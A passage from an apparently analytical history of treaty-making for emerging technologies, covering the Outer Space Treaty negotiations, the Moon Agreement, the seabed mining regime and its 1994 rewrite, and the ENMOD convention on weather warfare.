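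The United States kept to the treaty's ban on claiming territory after it won the race to the Moon. In 1969, the year the Apollo 11 crew planted an American flag there, Congress declared by law that this was not a claim of sovereignty. The ban did not settle whether a state or company could own minerals it removed from the ground, which became a separate dispute.

### Tracking stations, visits and reports

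The longest argument was about ground stations. A spacecraft in orbit passes out of range of any single station within minutes, so a space programme needs stations in many countries. The United States had agreements with Australia, Brazil, Japan and Mexico, among others. The Soviet Union had no comparable network and wanted the treaty to help it build one.

Platon Morozov, the head of the Soviet delegation, explained that under the proposal, if state A let state B build a tracking station on its territory, A would have to give state C the same opportunity. A could still refuse both. This is called a most-favoured-nation clause and is common in trade agreements.

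The American delegation replied that such a clause would penalise cooperation, because a country that hosted one foreign station would have to accept requests from every other space power, including future ones, while a country that hosted none would have no such obligation. Twelve states supported the United States, including Britain, Canada, Lebanon and Mexico. The Soviet Union offered to pay the hosts' expenses but did not withdraw the demand, and it refused to formally adopt other articles until the matter was settled.

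State Department officials suspected that Moscow was stalling until a treaty suited it better politically. Dembling and Arons think Moscow wanted a worldwide network like the American one. Their explanation is more convincing, since offering to pay would have been an odd way to stall. On 22 September Rusk, the secretary of state, warned Soviet diplomats that if they insisted, the two powers might be the only countries to sign.

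The Soviet government eventually accepted a much weaker duty. A state that hosts a foreign tracking station must "consider on a basis of equality" requests from other states, and any new station needs the host's agreement. Buono suggests that Soviet officials were also alarmed by the prospect of American stations on their own soil. This is hard to reconcile with Morozov's explanation, under which a country that hosted no foreign stations had no obligations.

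The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over visits to stations on the Moon that nobody had yet designed. The United States took its draft from the Antarctic Treaty and wanted all stations open "at all times". The Soviet Union accepted the principle of visits but wanted them to be based on "reciprocity" and held at times agreed by both sides. Delegates struggled to define reciprocity. A state that never asked to inspect anyone might claim the right to refuse all visitors. A country with no station of its own might have no right to visit any, and a country with one station might be allowed into only one of a rival's five.

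Under Goldberg's narrower reading, a state that refused visitors could expect refusal in return, but a state could not avoid inspection merely by never asking to inspect others. Japan and Italy, which usually sided with the United States, accepted the Soviet concern that a badly timed visit could endanger a crew. In September the American delegation dropped "at all times" and proposed that visitors give reasonable advance notice so both sides could take precautions. Goldberg later told senators that the Antarctic rules had not fully suited the Moon, because astronauts have limited oxygen and cannot easily travel across the surface.

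In *The Province of All Mankind*, Buono presents the outcome as a trade in which the Soviet Union gave up equal access to tracking stations and the United States accepted reciprocity on the Moon. The trade may have been less direct, because by September the two sides had nearly settled the text on visits and the Soviet delegation was withholding its formal approval as leverage on tracking. The wording did not settle whether a host can use the notice period to keep visitors out. Goldberg said it cannot, but no state had built a station on the Moon by 2026, so his view had not been tested.

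Reporting was the easiest of the three to settle. The United States wanted states to describe their space activities promptly to the UN, but the Soviet Union, whose programme was secret, would accept only voluntary reporting. Egypt proposed a compromise, and the treaty keeps one sentence from it, under which the UN should pass on the information it receives. The two sides then borrowed the phrase "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable" from the Antarctic Treaty. Each state judges for itself what is practicable, so the requirement is less binding than it sounds. The only firm duty the Soviet Union accepted was that states immediately report dangers to astronauts.

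Visits, tracking stations and reporting were difficult subjects partly because they were new. No resolution had dealt with visits or tracking stations. But rules on tracking and reporting would also have affected existing programmes. A rule on tracking stations, for example, would have changed the value of agreements the United States had already made, whereas a ban on owning the Moon deprived no country of anything it had. Visits were difficult for a different reason, because the delegates were extending a quarrel about inspection that the United States and the Soviet Union had been having on Earth for twenty years.

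Some questions were still unsettled late in the negotiations. On 30 November, according to a State Department editorial note, Goldberg reported that the Legal Subcommittee was working on the definition of outer space. Johnson announced the agreement on 8 December, but the treaty does not say where space begins. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty unanimously on 19 December. Sixty states signed it on 27 January 1967, and the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to none in April.

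### Who wrote the treaty

Every UN member could vote on the treaty, but very few helped write it. The 28 committee members made up less than a quarter of the UN, and the United States and the Soviet Union had largely chosen them. Political loyalty mattered at least as much in the selection as scientific capacity, the criterion that Western officials cited. Nigeria wanted to join in 1961 and appeared to have both powers' support until the Soviet Union vetoed it less than 36 hours before the vote. Officials replaced Nigeria's name with Sierra Leone's by hand on the printed draft resolution.

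The United States and the Soviet Union settled the committee's texts in private before other states saw them, much as they had done with the 1963 resolution on orbital weapons. They had also negotiated the 1963 Declaration privately for six months, but Adlai Stevenson, Goldberg's predecessor, then told the Assembly that states had written it "by public debate on a floodlit stage".

Even close allies learned of decisions late. In 1966, shortly before the United States submitted a draft treaty, American diplomats told Britain, Canada and Australia that it had none. That autumn Morozov asked Goldberg to keep confidential how much they had agreed on, and Goldberg did so. After Johnson's announcement, the *New York Times* printed the text on 9 December, four days before the UN Secretariat received a copy. Most delegations had only a few days to study it at the end of an unusually long session,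 so they could approve it but had no realistic chance to change it.

Consensus favoured well-staffed delegations, since an absent state could not object. In 1966, Chad missed every meeting of the committee and its Legal Subcommittee, and Sierra Leone missed half of the subcommittee's meetings. Dembling and Arons nevertheless state that all 28 members were present at the 1966 session, and Dembling (1997) repeated this thirty years later in *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*. They seem to have treated the membership list as an attendance record.

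Chad was short of diplomatic staff. In May 1966 its embassy in Washington had three full-time employees. In 1962 its ambassador, Adam Malick Sow, represented Chad in Washington, on one of the General Assembly's main committees, and on the space committee and both its subcommittees. Segregated housing in Washington made it expensive and sometimes humiliating for African governments to station more staff there. The United States and the Soviet Union also arranged meetings at short notice, agreeing less than four weeks in advance to meet in Geneva in July 1966.

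India's capable delegate, Krishna Rao, had pressed for years for the complete demilitarisation of space and for strict rules against contamination. In July 1966 he brought a full draft treaty of his own. Lebanon's representative persuaded him not to submit it, for fear of disturbing the fragile cooperation between the two powers. The draft has never come to light, so it is impossible to say whether it would have improved the final treaty.

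William Tubman, the president of Liberia, which had no seat on the committee, went further than Rao and asked the UN to slow exploration itself. He proposed that, for a time, states conduct only those space experiments they had jointly approved in advance. The surviving text of his speech suggests "five years perhaps", while *The Province of All Mankind* gives a period of up to ten. Tubman argued that inventions had often brought misery before people understood them, citing the cotton gin's link to slavery and the spinning jenny's to child labour. He said poor countries would share the consequences of a disaster in space although they had no part in the race. His proposal would have allowed time to write rules before the technology advanced further, but it required the two leading states to stop racing, and they did not take it up.

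Many space lawyers think consensus protects small states, because any member can block a text. Nandasiri Jasentuliyana, who spent much of his career in the UN's space office, credited consensus with enabling small and developing countries to help write space law.

The negotiations of 1966 offer some support for this view. Brazil and other developing countries objected that the Soviet draft mentioned the benefit of all countries, whatever their level of development, only in its preamble, where it would not be binding. They had the phrase moved into the first article. Countries that hosted tracking stations helped defeat the main Soviet demand. Buono concludes that developing countries made important contributions to the treaty.

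These successes had limits. The states that resisted the Soviet proposal on tracking had US support. Egypt asked that space powers be required to provide facilities to countries without space programmes, but its request failed. When American senators asked whether the first article obliged the United States to share its communications satellites, Goldberg answered that the article stated general goals and that any sharing would need separate agreements. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then stated for the record that the United States remained free to decide how it shared the benefits.

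On balance, consensus protected small states from a text they could not tolerate but gave them little influence over its contents. A delegation that blocked the treaty would have had to defy both powers at once, and some depended on one of them for aid. The problem has continued since the Cold War. Since 2009, about a fifth of the committee's members have been absent in an average year, and roughly another quarter have attended without speaking.

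### Rescue and liability

The treaty gave the rescue of astronauts and liability for damage only one article each because more detailed agreements on both were already being prepared. By October 1965 the Legal Subcommittee had almost finished a draft on rescue and had made progress on one about liability. Some delegates feared that short articles in the main treaty would make this work less urgent. India and Australia wanted the treaty to mention the agreements still to come, but Lebanon's delegate doubted that a treaty could refer to one that did not exist. The Assembly addressed the concern about urgency in its resolution endorsing the treaty, which asked the committee to finish both agreements.

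Negotiators completed the Rescue Agreement within a year of the treaty, and states signed it in April 1968. A party that learns of astronauts in distress must inform the launching authority and the UN. If the astronauts come down on its territory, it must take all possible steps to rescue them and then return them safely and promptly. A state must also return a fallen spacecraft on request, at the launching state's expense. The United States and the Soviet Union both had reason to want these rules, since either might have a crew land in a foreign country.

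Agreement on liability took until 1972 because it involved money and the possibility that a judge would rule on claims. In 1966 India had proposed making states "absolutely" liable, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. The subcommittee declined to put this into the treaty while it was still debating the idea. The Liability Convention adopted it for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, where victims cannot protect themselves. If one spacecraft damages another in space, the launching state pays only if it was at fault.

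A state that suffers damage presents its claim through diplomatic channels. If the two governments do not settle within a year, either can demand a three-member commission. Each side chooses one member, and they choose the third together. The commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. The United States and the Soviet Union had disagreed about outside judges since the early 1960s, and this was the most that both would accept. Canada and three other states abstained when the Assembly voted on the convention because they wanted binding decisions.

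Canada then became the first country to make a claim under the convention. On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a large, thinly populated area. Canadian and American teams searched for the pieces for months, which cost Canada about 14 million Canadian dollars. Nobody was hurt, and the convention defines damage as harm to people or property, so it was unclear whether it covered the cost of a search. Canada argued that the debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use, and claimed about 6 million dollars.

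The two governments negotiated without a commission. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million dollars without admitting legal liability. Canada recovered half of what it claimed and about a fifth of what it had spent. The result was modest, but the rules gave Canada a recognised basis for its claim, and the Soviet Union paid even though the accident had injured no one.

### Membership and recent criticism

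The Outer Space Treaty had 92 parties in June 1997, according to Dembling. It now has 118, according to *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026). All five countries that had made soft landings on the Moon by early 2024 are parties: the United States, Russia, China, India and Japan.

Barentine and Venkatesan, who are astronomers, call the treaty a weak instrument that relies on goodwill. It has no means of enforcement and no procedure that definitively resolves disputes, a gap that Goldberg and Morozov left to save time. They also doubt that the treaty can adequately regulate private companies. It requires governments to authorise and supervise these companies, but the astronomers argue that the United States is retreating from this duty under commercial pressure. They expect that the countries that reach the best sites on the Moon first will keep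 them in practice, because later arrivals must avoid interfering with existing operations. If they are right, the ban on territorial claims will matter less than the negotiators hoped, even if no one openly breaks it.

Some of their historical claims are too sweeping. They write that only two states could launch spacecraft when the treaty was made, which overlooks France. They also write that the process "wholly shut out" developing nations, but Brazil, Egypt and India took part and changed some of the wording and a little of the substance. That description is more accurate for Indigenous nations, which had no seat, and for the many states outside the committee.

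The astronomers still consider the treaty "our best option to date". They want future law to recognise space as an environment with its own value, and they want governments to make launch licences conditional on environmental effects. Each government could change its licensing rules on its own. A new treaty would be harder because the space committee still works by consensus and now has more than 100 members, up from 28.

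## Rules for mining the Moon and the deep seabed

The Outer Space Treaty barred states from claiming the Moon but left open who would own minerals dug out of it. During the 1970s, UN negotiators tried to settle that question and a similar one about the deep seabed, when nobody was mining either place. They declared the minerals of both places the "common heritage of mankind" and promised a share of the benefits to countries that did no mining. Fewer than twenty states have joined the Moon Agreement of 1979. Most industrial countries also stayed out of the 1982 seabed rules until governments rewrote them in 1994.

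### Article 11 of the Moon Agreement

The space committee's Legal Subcommittee drafted the Moon Agreement between 1972 and 1979, under the same consensus rule as the 1967 treaty. Nobody was mining the Moon or close to doing so, although by then American astronauts had brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil, and Soviet probes about 300 grams.

Article 11 of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. No state, company or person may own the surface, the ground beneath it or resources "in place". The parties commit to setting up an international regime to govern mining "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". One of its main purposes would be to share the benefits equitably among all parties, giving special consideration to developing countries and to countries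 that had contributed to exploring the Moon.

The article gives no percentages, creates no agency and does not explain how the future regime would make decisions. It is also unclear about what a company may do before the regime exists. It bans owning resources "in place", which suggests that a mineral can become property once someone has dug it up. Article 6 lets states collect samples and use lunar materials to support scientific missions. But the ban is "without prejudice" to the future regime, which could therefore impose its own terms on a mine that was already running.

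The Soviet Union resisted the phrase "common heritage" in the Moon Agreement for most of the 1970s. It accepted the phrase in 1979, after delegates added that the idea "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement", so that nobody could apply a broader meaning from the seabed talks. The General Assembly adopted the agreement without a vote that December.

### Why the states that let it pass did not join

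The United States had supported the agreement in the committee, and its negotiators maintained that Article 11 did not forbid mining in the meantime. Opposition came from people who had not taken part in the negotiations. The L5 Society, a group of enthusiasts who wanted to build colonies in space, hired Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who had worked on the seabed negotiations, to lobby against the agreement. The society's supporters argued that no investor would pay for a lunar mine without knowing what a future conference would take. Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, also objected, and the Carter administration never signed.

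According to LegaCarta's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, a summary in a database of trade treaties, the United States and Russia stayed out of the treaty mainly because of its common heritage declaration. Both could have blocked the text in committee but did not, because objecting would have meant openly defying the other members, and staying silent committed them to nothing. The wording also allowed each delegation to keep its own interpretation, but the US Senate and the aerospace companies had no reason to accept the most favourable one.

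Developing countries, the intended beneficiaries, mostly stayed out too. They probably saw little point in agreeing to share lunar wealth with other countries that could not reach the Moon either. The agreement needed only five ratifications to enter into force but did not get them until 1984, according to *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later* (Mayer, 2022). The 1967 treaty took less than nine months to enter into force. Mayer counts eighteen parties to the agreement in January 2018, none of which launched its own astronauts or planned to. France and India have signed but not ratified it.

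Saudi Arabia, which joined the Moon Agreement in 2012, gave notice in January 2023 that it would withdraw, and its departure a year later left seventeen parties. It had recently signed the Artemis Accords, a set of American-sponsored principles for exploring the Moon that accept mining. The timing suggests that the two decisions were connected, although a country can take part in both agreements, as Australia does.

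### National mining laws and the committee's new principles

The regime promised in Article 11 of the Moon Agreement does not exist, and several governments have passed laws without it. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell the space resources they extract, but disclaims US sovereignty over the places where they extract them. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed their own laws. In 2020 President Trump ordered the State Department to object to any attempt to treat the Moon Agreement as customary law, which could bind states that never joined it.

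The Artemis Accords, also from 2020, affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under the 1967 treaty. More than fifty states had signed them by the end of 2025, but China and Russia had not. The Accords are political commitments that create no legal duties, but they may influence how states interpret the treaty, because international law gives weight to what a treaty's parties do and accept in practice.

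The space committee returned to the subject in 2021, when its Legal Subcommittee set up a working group on space resources with a work plan running to 2027. In 2025 the group began discussing draft recommended principles, which the General Assembly could adopt as a non-binding resolution. Such a resolution might still lead to a treaty, as the 1963 declaration did, but delegates now have to reconcile their text with existing mining laws, and there were none in 1963.

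### Forecasts of a seabed fortune

The seabed negotiations started from a forecast about mining polymetallic nodules. These are lumps of rock, often the size of a potato, that lie on the ocean floor several kilometres down and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. A British expedition aboard HMS *Challenger* found them in 1873. In a widely read 1965 book, the American mining engineer John Mero argued that the nodules could supply some metals for thousands of years and that mining them would soon be profitable.

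Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, drew on Mero's figures in a speech to the General Assembly in November 1967. He warned that the countries with the best technology would divide the seabed among themselves, and proposed that an international agency manage it for everyone. He estimated that an agency created in 1970 might earn about $6 billion a year by 1975. In 1970 the Assembly declared, with no votes against, that the seabed beyond national limits was the common heritage of mankind.

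The forecasts looked credible for another decade. Companies from North America, Western Europe and Japan formed consortia to develop the equipment, and in 1978 one consortium raised several hundred tonnes of nodules from the Pacific floor. The CIA used nodule mining as the cover story for a ship it built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine, and the press readily believed it. But metal prices fell in the early 1980s, and the consortia shelved their plans. As of early December 2026, commercial mining of the international seabed has not begun.

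Delegates argued over money and control, and believed there was a great deal of both to distribute. They had little trouble defining what they were regulating, because everyone knew what a nodule was. Secret mining was not much of a concern either, because a mining ship has to work in the open above its site for months.

### The rules of 1982

More than 150 states took part in the UN conference on the law of the sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982. It worked by consensus for most of that time, but its rules allowed a vote once efforts to agree had failed. The resulting convention covers far more than mining, including fishing zones and the passage of ships through straits. Its section on the seabed created the International Seabed Authority, with its own mining company, the Enterprise.

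A company that wanted to mine had to identify an area large enough for two mines of equal value. The Authority would give it one half and reserve the other for the Enterprise or for developing countries. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable mining technology on the open market, the company had to supply the Enterprise with the technology it used itself, on fair commercial terms. Member states had to give the Enterprise an interest-free loan for half the cost of its first mine and guarantee its loans for the rest.

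The convention also limited production for 25 years, starting five years before the first commercial mine opened. It tied the limit to world nickel consumption. Seabed miners could produce enough to meet all the growth in consumption from the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth after that.

Suppose the world uses 700,000 tonnes of nickel a year just before the 25 years begin, and consumption grows by 3% annually. It rises by about 111,500 tonnes over the first five years, and by another 129,200 tonnes by the fifth year of mining. The ceiling for that year is the first increase plus 60% of the second (77,500 tonnes), or 189,000 tonnes.

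These limits protected countries that mined the same metals on land. Some were poor, such as Zambia and Zaire, but Canada, then a leading nickel exporter, was among the strongest advocates of a ceiling, so the formula did more than transfer wealth from rich countries to poor ones. It was also based on steady growth in the nickel market of the 1970s. The world now uses several times as much nickel as it did then, and Indonesia, a minor producer when the talks began, mines more than half of it.

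### The vote and the American refusal

American governments had not always opposed sharing. In 1970 President Nixon proposed a treaty under which seabed mining would pay royalties to an international body, mainly to help developing countries. In 1976 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger offered to help finance the Enterprise. A 1980 law let American companies mine without a treaty, but it also set up a trust fund, to be funded by a tax on seabed minerals, for sharing revenue under a future treaty.

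Ronald Reagan ordered a review of the draft soon after he took office in 1981, and in January 1982 he listed the changes he required. He objected to compulsory transfers of private technology and to production limits, but much of his list was about control. He wanted the influence of the United States and other industrial countries over decisions to match their interests, and he refused to accept a clause under which three-quarters of the parties could later change the mining system for all of them.

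The conference made some concessions, but not enough for the United States, which demanded a vote. On 30 April 1982, 130 states voted for the convention and four against, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting against it, largely for reasons unrelated to mining. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. In July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign.

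The American government then treated most of the convention, including the rules on navigation, as customary law that already applied to everyone, and rejected only the seabed part. Under the 1980 law, it issued four exploration licences in 1984, ten years before the convention took effect (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It issued no more for the next four decades.

### How governments rewrote the seabed rules

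By 1990 the convention was approaching the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force, nearly all from developing countries. These countries might have to pay for the Authority without the richest countries, and no mine was likely to bring in revenue for years. The UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, opened informal consultations that summer. The General Assembly adopted the resulting agreement on 28 July 1994, less than four months before the convention took effect.

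| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Ceiling tied to nickel consumption | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Technology | Companies must supply it to the Enterprise if it cannot buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise buys it commercially or obtains it through joint ventures |
| Money for the Enterprise | Member states lend or guarantee the cost of its first mine | No duty to pay |
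| Decisions in the Council | Majorities of two-thirds or three-quarters on most matters | Major consumers, investors or exporters can each block a decision as a group |
| Later changes to the mining system | Three-quarters of the parties could bind the rest | Clause no longer applies |

The 1994 agreement kept the common heritage principle, the reserved areas and the duty to share benefits. It also guaranteed a seat on the Authority's 36-member Council to the country with the largest economy, meaning the United States. Germany, Japan, France, Britain and Russia joined the convention within three years. President Clinton signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention, but the full Senate never voted on either. The seat is still reserved for the United States. At the July 2026 Council elections, Italy took a seat on the understanding that it would give it up if the United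 States joined, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

The negotiators called the new text an agreement on "implementation" rather than an "amendment". The agreement provided that it would prevail wherever it conflicted with the convention, and that any later ratification of the convention would count as consent to both. This avoided the convention's amendment procedures, which could not have finished in time. The approach worked because almost nobody wanted to defend the old rules in court, and no state voted against the change.

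The rewriting is encouraging for anyone who worries that early rules will lock in early mistakes. It also cost unusually little, because no company had built a mine relying on the 1982 terms, so nobody lost income when they changed. Collingridge expected correction to become harder as an industry grows around a technology, but here no industry had developed yet. The developing countries gave up only forecast revenue, and in return the Authority gained members who could fund it.

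A revision procedure alone would not have been enough. Article 18 of the Moon Agreement required the General Assembly to consider after ten years whether the text needed changing. That review was also due in 1994, and the Assembly took no action. Few states had ratified the agreement, and it offered no other benefits, comparable to fishing zones in the law of the sea, that would have brought the space powers back to negotiate.

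### The unfinished mining code

The 1994 agreement left the detailed rules for mining to the Authority, which has adopted regulations for exploration but not for commercial extraction. Its Council finished a second reading of 107 draft regulations in July 2025, but the text still had many brackets around disputed wording, according to IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep Sea Mining Code* (2025). The Council discussed a third version in July 2026, then asked for a roadmap towards adoption and scheduled further sessions for March and July 2027.

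Much of the delay comes from concern about environmental damage, which had little place in the bargaining of the 1970s. Scientists know little about life on the deep seabed, and by the end of the July session the Earth Negotiations Bulletin had counted 46 countries that wanted a moratorium or precautionary pause. Delegates also disagree about how to price environmental damage that nobody can yet measure. Some doubt that mining will produce much revenue to share. One delegate worried that it might earn the Authority "little money", and countries that mine on land expect compensation. The Enterprise still has an interim director and does not yet operate a mine.

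The negotiators of the 1994 agreement foresaw delay and included a clause to prevent it. A state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can require the Council to finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider the application. Nauru, a Pacific island state, used this clause in 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The Council had not finished the regulations when the deadline passed in July 2023.

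In 2025 the company turned to the United States. That April, President Trump signed an order to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters, and the company's American subsidiary applied under the 1980 law. Congress meant that law to be temporary, as opponents of the project point out in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). But the United States never joined the convention that was supposed to replace it.

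The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences, changed its rules in January 2026 so that companies could apply to explore and to mine at the same time. In August, NOAA announced in *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) that The Metals Company's combined application for part of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, was complete. The company expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The permit would be the first that any government has issued for commercial mining of the international seabed. Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026) reports that the administration also awarded exploration leases in November, but those leases cover American federal waters, not the international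 seabed.

The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, has warned that unilateral mining would violate international law. The United States argues that a country outside the convention may license its own companies. Parties to the convention must refuse to recognise rights to minerals taken outside its rules, which could make the metal harder to sell. The parties have found it difficult to agree on anything stronger, and in July 2026 they could not reach consensus on whether to ask the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an opinion.

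The company also still holds exploration contracts with the Authority, through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. In 2026 these subsidiaries brought the first contentious cases heard by the seabed chamber, over the Authority's inquiry into possible breaches by contractors. On 18 July the chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process and give the companies enough information to respond. It did not decide who was right, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) explains. Two days later the Council took up the Nauru subsidiary's request for a contract extension, which it approved. Greenpeace accused the company of using data gathered under these contracts to support its American applications.

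Applications made outside the convention also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority had reserved for the Enterprise. The areas set aside for poorer countries in 1982, and kept in 1994, could therefore be among the first opened to mining under an American permit.

### Detail or redistribution

One explanation for these failures is that the drafters tried to settle too much too soon. The nickel formula is good evidence for this, because it fixed numbers for a market decades ahead and negotiators discarded it in 1994. The Space Review's *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty* argues that the 1967 treaty, by contrast, was deliberately worded openly, which helped it survive because powerful states could adapt it to new interests.

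But the Moon Agreement failed over a provision that was vague. Article 11 left the sharing of benefits to a later negotiation, and American opponents attacked it because they could not tell what terms that negotiation would produce. Miners do not always prefer fewer rules, either. In 2026 the International Seabed Authority's contractors blamed their slow exploration on the lack of regulations for extraction. Detailed rules seem to have done harm mainly where they fixed quantities that nobody could forecast.

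The other explanation is that both texts required the few countries able to mine to share their gains with the rest. The space lawyers Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) support part of this account. They find that criticism of the Moon Agreement is almost exclusively about common heritage and the related property rights, although they consider most of it unjustified. In the 1970s the leading states also knew that they were the likely miners, so they could be fairly sure that they would have to share gains, even if they were unsure how much. The uncertainty that Brennan and Buchanan relied on was therefore largely missing.

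Opposition to redistribution explains why industrial countries rejected the rules better than the rules' level of detail does, but these countries did not oppose all redistribution. Nixon offered royalties, and nearly every industrial country accepted a duty to share benefits in 1994. They had refused to hand over technology, finance a competitor or accept terms that a majority could change without their consent. The Moon Agreement did not explicitly require any of this, but it gave the space powers no assurance that the future regime would not. It is harder to explain why the United States still has not joined the convention, since the 1994 agreement met most of Reagan's objections. Ratification needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and enough senators have opposed any international body with power over American mining to keep the convention from a vote.

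## The 1970s talks on weather warfare and future weapons of mass destruction

While the seabed conference argued over mining revenue, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a smaller body in Geneva, was discussing weapons, most of which nobody had built. Thirty states took part in 1976. The United States and the Soviet Union chaired the committee jointly, and it made decisions by consensus. A Soviet proposal to ban the use of the environment as a weapon went through the committee and became a treaty in 1977. Another Soviet proposal, to ban every new type of weapon of mass destruction, did not become a treaty, and UN members were still voting on resolutions about it in November 2026.

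### Rainmaking over Laos

From March 1967 to July 1972, American aircraft secretly seeded clouds, mostly over Laos. They flew more than 2,600 missions, releasing silver iodide and lead iodide to increase rainfall and soften the roads of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south. Military intelligence estimated that rainfall rose by up to 30% in limited areas. Defense Department officials conceded to the Senate in 1974 that the results had been limited and that they could not verify them.

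Newspapers exposed the programme in 1971 and 1972, and in July 1973 the US Senate voted 82 to 10 for a treaty against such methods. A year later, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to discuss the subject. The Soviet Union submitted its own draft to the General Assembly in the autumn of 1974. On 21 August 1975, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to the Geneva committee.

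The only state known to have used weather as a weapon in war had stopped doing so three years earlier. It was giving up a method that its own officials doubted and that had become embarrassing once the public learned of it.

### The threshold

The resulting convention, usually called ENMOD, covers any technique for changing the Earth or outer space by deliberately manipulating natural processes. According to the Red Cross's fact sheet, ICRC (2026), a use is illegal only if it is hostile, harms another party to the convention, and has "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. Parties remain free to research and develop the techniques.

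The 1974 Soviet draft had no such threshold and also banned preparations for use. Soviet delegates explained that the threshold came from reconciling Soviet and American views (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, 1976). The American delegation argued that without it, states would quarrel over trivial incidents and make accusations that nobody could prove. That worry was reasonable, because storms and droughts also occur naturally and a victim would struggle to show that an enemy had caused one.

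Several governments would accept the threshold only if somebody defined it, so the committee recorded its understanding of the three words:

- "Widespread" means covering an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- "Long-lasting" means lasting for months, or about a season.
- "Severe" means involving serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, resources or other assets.

Because "or" joins the terms, meeting one is enough. An artificial storm that flooded only fifty square kilometres for a week would still be illegal if it seriously harmed the people there.

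These definitions, known as understandings, are in the committee's report, not in the treaty. West Germany wanted them to be part of the treaty, while Brazil considered them unsatisfactory and preferred to leave them in the report. On its *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* page, the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) calls the understandings an integral part of the convention, but then says that the convention does not incorporate them.

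It is also unclear how the threshold applies to rainmaking, the only kind of weather warfare anyone had tried. Early in the 1976 session, the American delegation said that rainmaking might not be expected to have effects on the necessary scale. But the committee then agreed on a list of phenomena, including changes in clouds and precipitation, that would presumably pass the threshold whenever a state caused them for hostile purposes. The American delegation endorsed this presumption in September. On that reading, repeating the Laos operation against a party to the convention would probably be illegal, although a lawyer could still argue that making roads muddy does not cause "destruction, damage or injury".

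### How states can complain

Under the identical drafts, a state that suspected a violation could consult the other party and then complain to the UN Security Council. Soviet delegates pointed out that earlier treaties on biological and seabed weapons used the same procedure. Sweden and the Netherlands objected that a permanent member of the Council could veto any investigation. The Netherlands wanted the UN Secretary-General, with the help of experts, to establish the facts first, but the Soviet Union refused to give such a political task to an administrator.

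The compromise was a committee of experts, which the Secretary-General must convene within a month of a request from any party, though no party has ever made one. The experts report their findings of fact to all parties but may not vote on matters of substance, and the Security Council still decides what to do. Italy doubted that the experts' work would have any practical effect on the Council.

### Earthquakes and herbicides

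The committee's list of phenomena also includes earthquakes, tsunamis, and changes in ocean currents and the ozone layer. West Germany protested that nobody could cause these on purpose, and that the draft did not mention diverting rivers, which was feasible. American and Soviet delegates replied that it was important to ban such techniques before anyone perfected them.

Mexico objected that the threshold might make smaller attacks lawful. To show this, its delegation rewrote the first article to say that each party "shall be entitled" to use the environment as a weapon so long as the effects stayed below the threshold. Mexico and Nigeria also complained that the committee was spending its time on a remote danger while neglecting nuclear testing. Romania thought the convention would be useful mainly if it led to other disarmament agreements.

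The committee worked by consensus, so Argentina and Mexico could have blocked the ENMOD text, which they openly rejected. They let the committee send it to the General Assembly because forwarding a draft did not commit them to it. The Assembly could decide by vote, and in December 1976 it endorsed the convention by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions.

ENMOD covered some herbicide spraying, which was already possible. The United States had sprayed thousands of square kilometres of South Vietnam, and in 1976 its delegation accepted that the convention would ban such spraying if it was hostile and passed the threshold. The parties confirmed this in 1992. The complaint that ENMOD banned only what nobody could do is therefore too strong, and it is fairer to say that it banned nothing the leading states still wanted to do.

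The ENMOD convention entered into force in October 1978. At the first review conference, in 1984, the parties concluded that states had complied, according to *Environmental modification ban observed*. They held a second review in 1992 and none since. Iraq's burning of Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991 probably fell outside the convention, partly because Iraq had never ratified it and partly because setting fire to a well does not obviously manipulate a natural process. In his history *New Types and Systems of WMD*, Zaleski (2011), a former UN disarmament official, puts ENMOD among the treaties on "rather exotic weapons" that states quickly shelved and practically forgot.

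### A treaty with a blank in it

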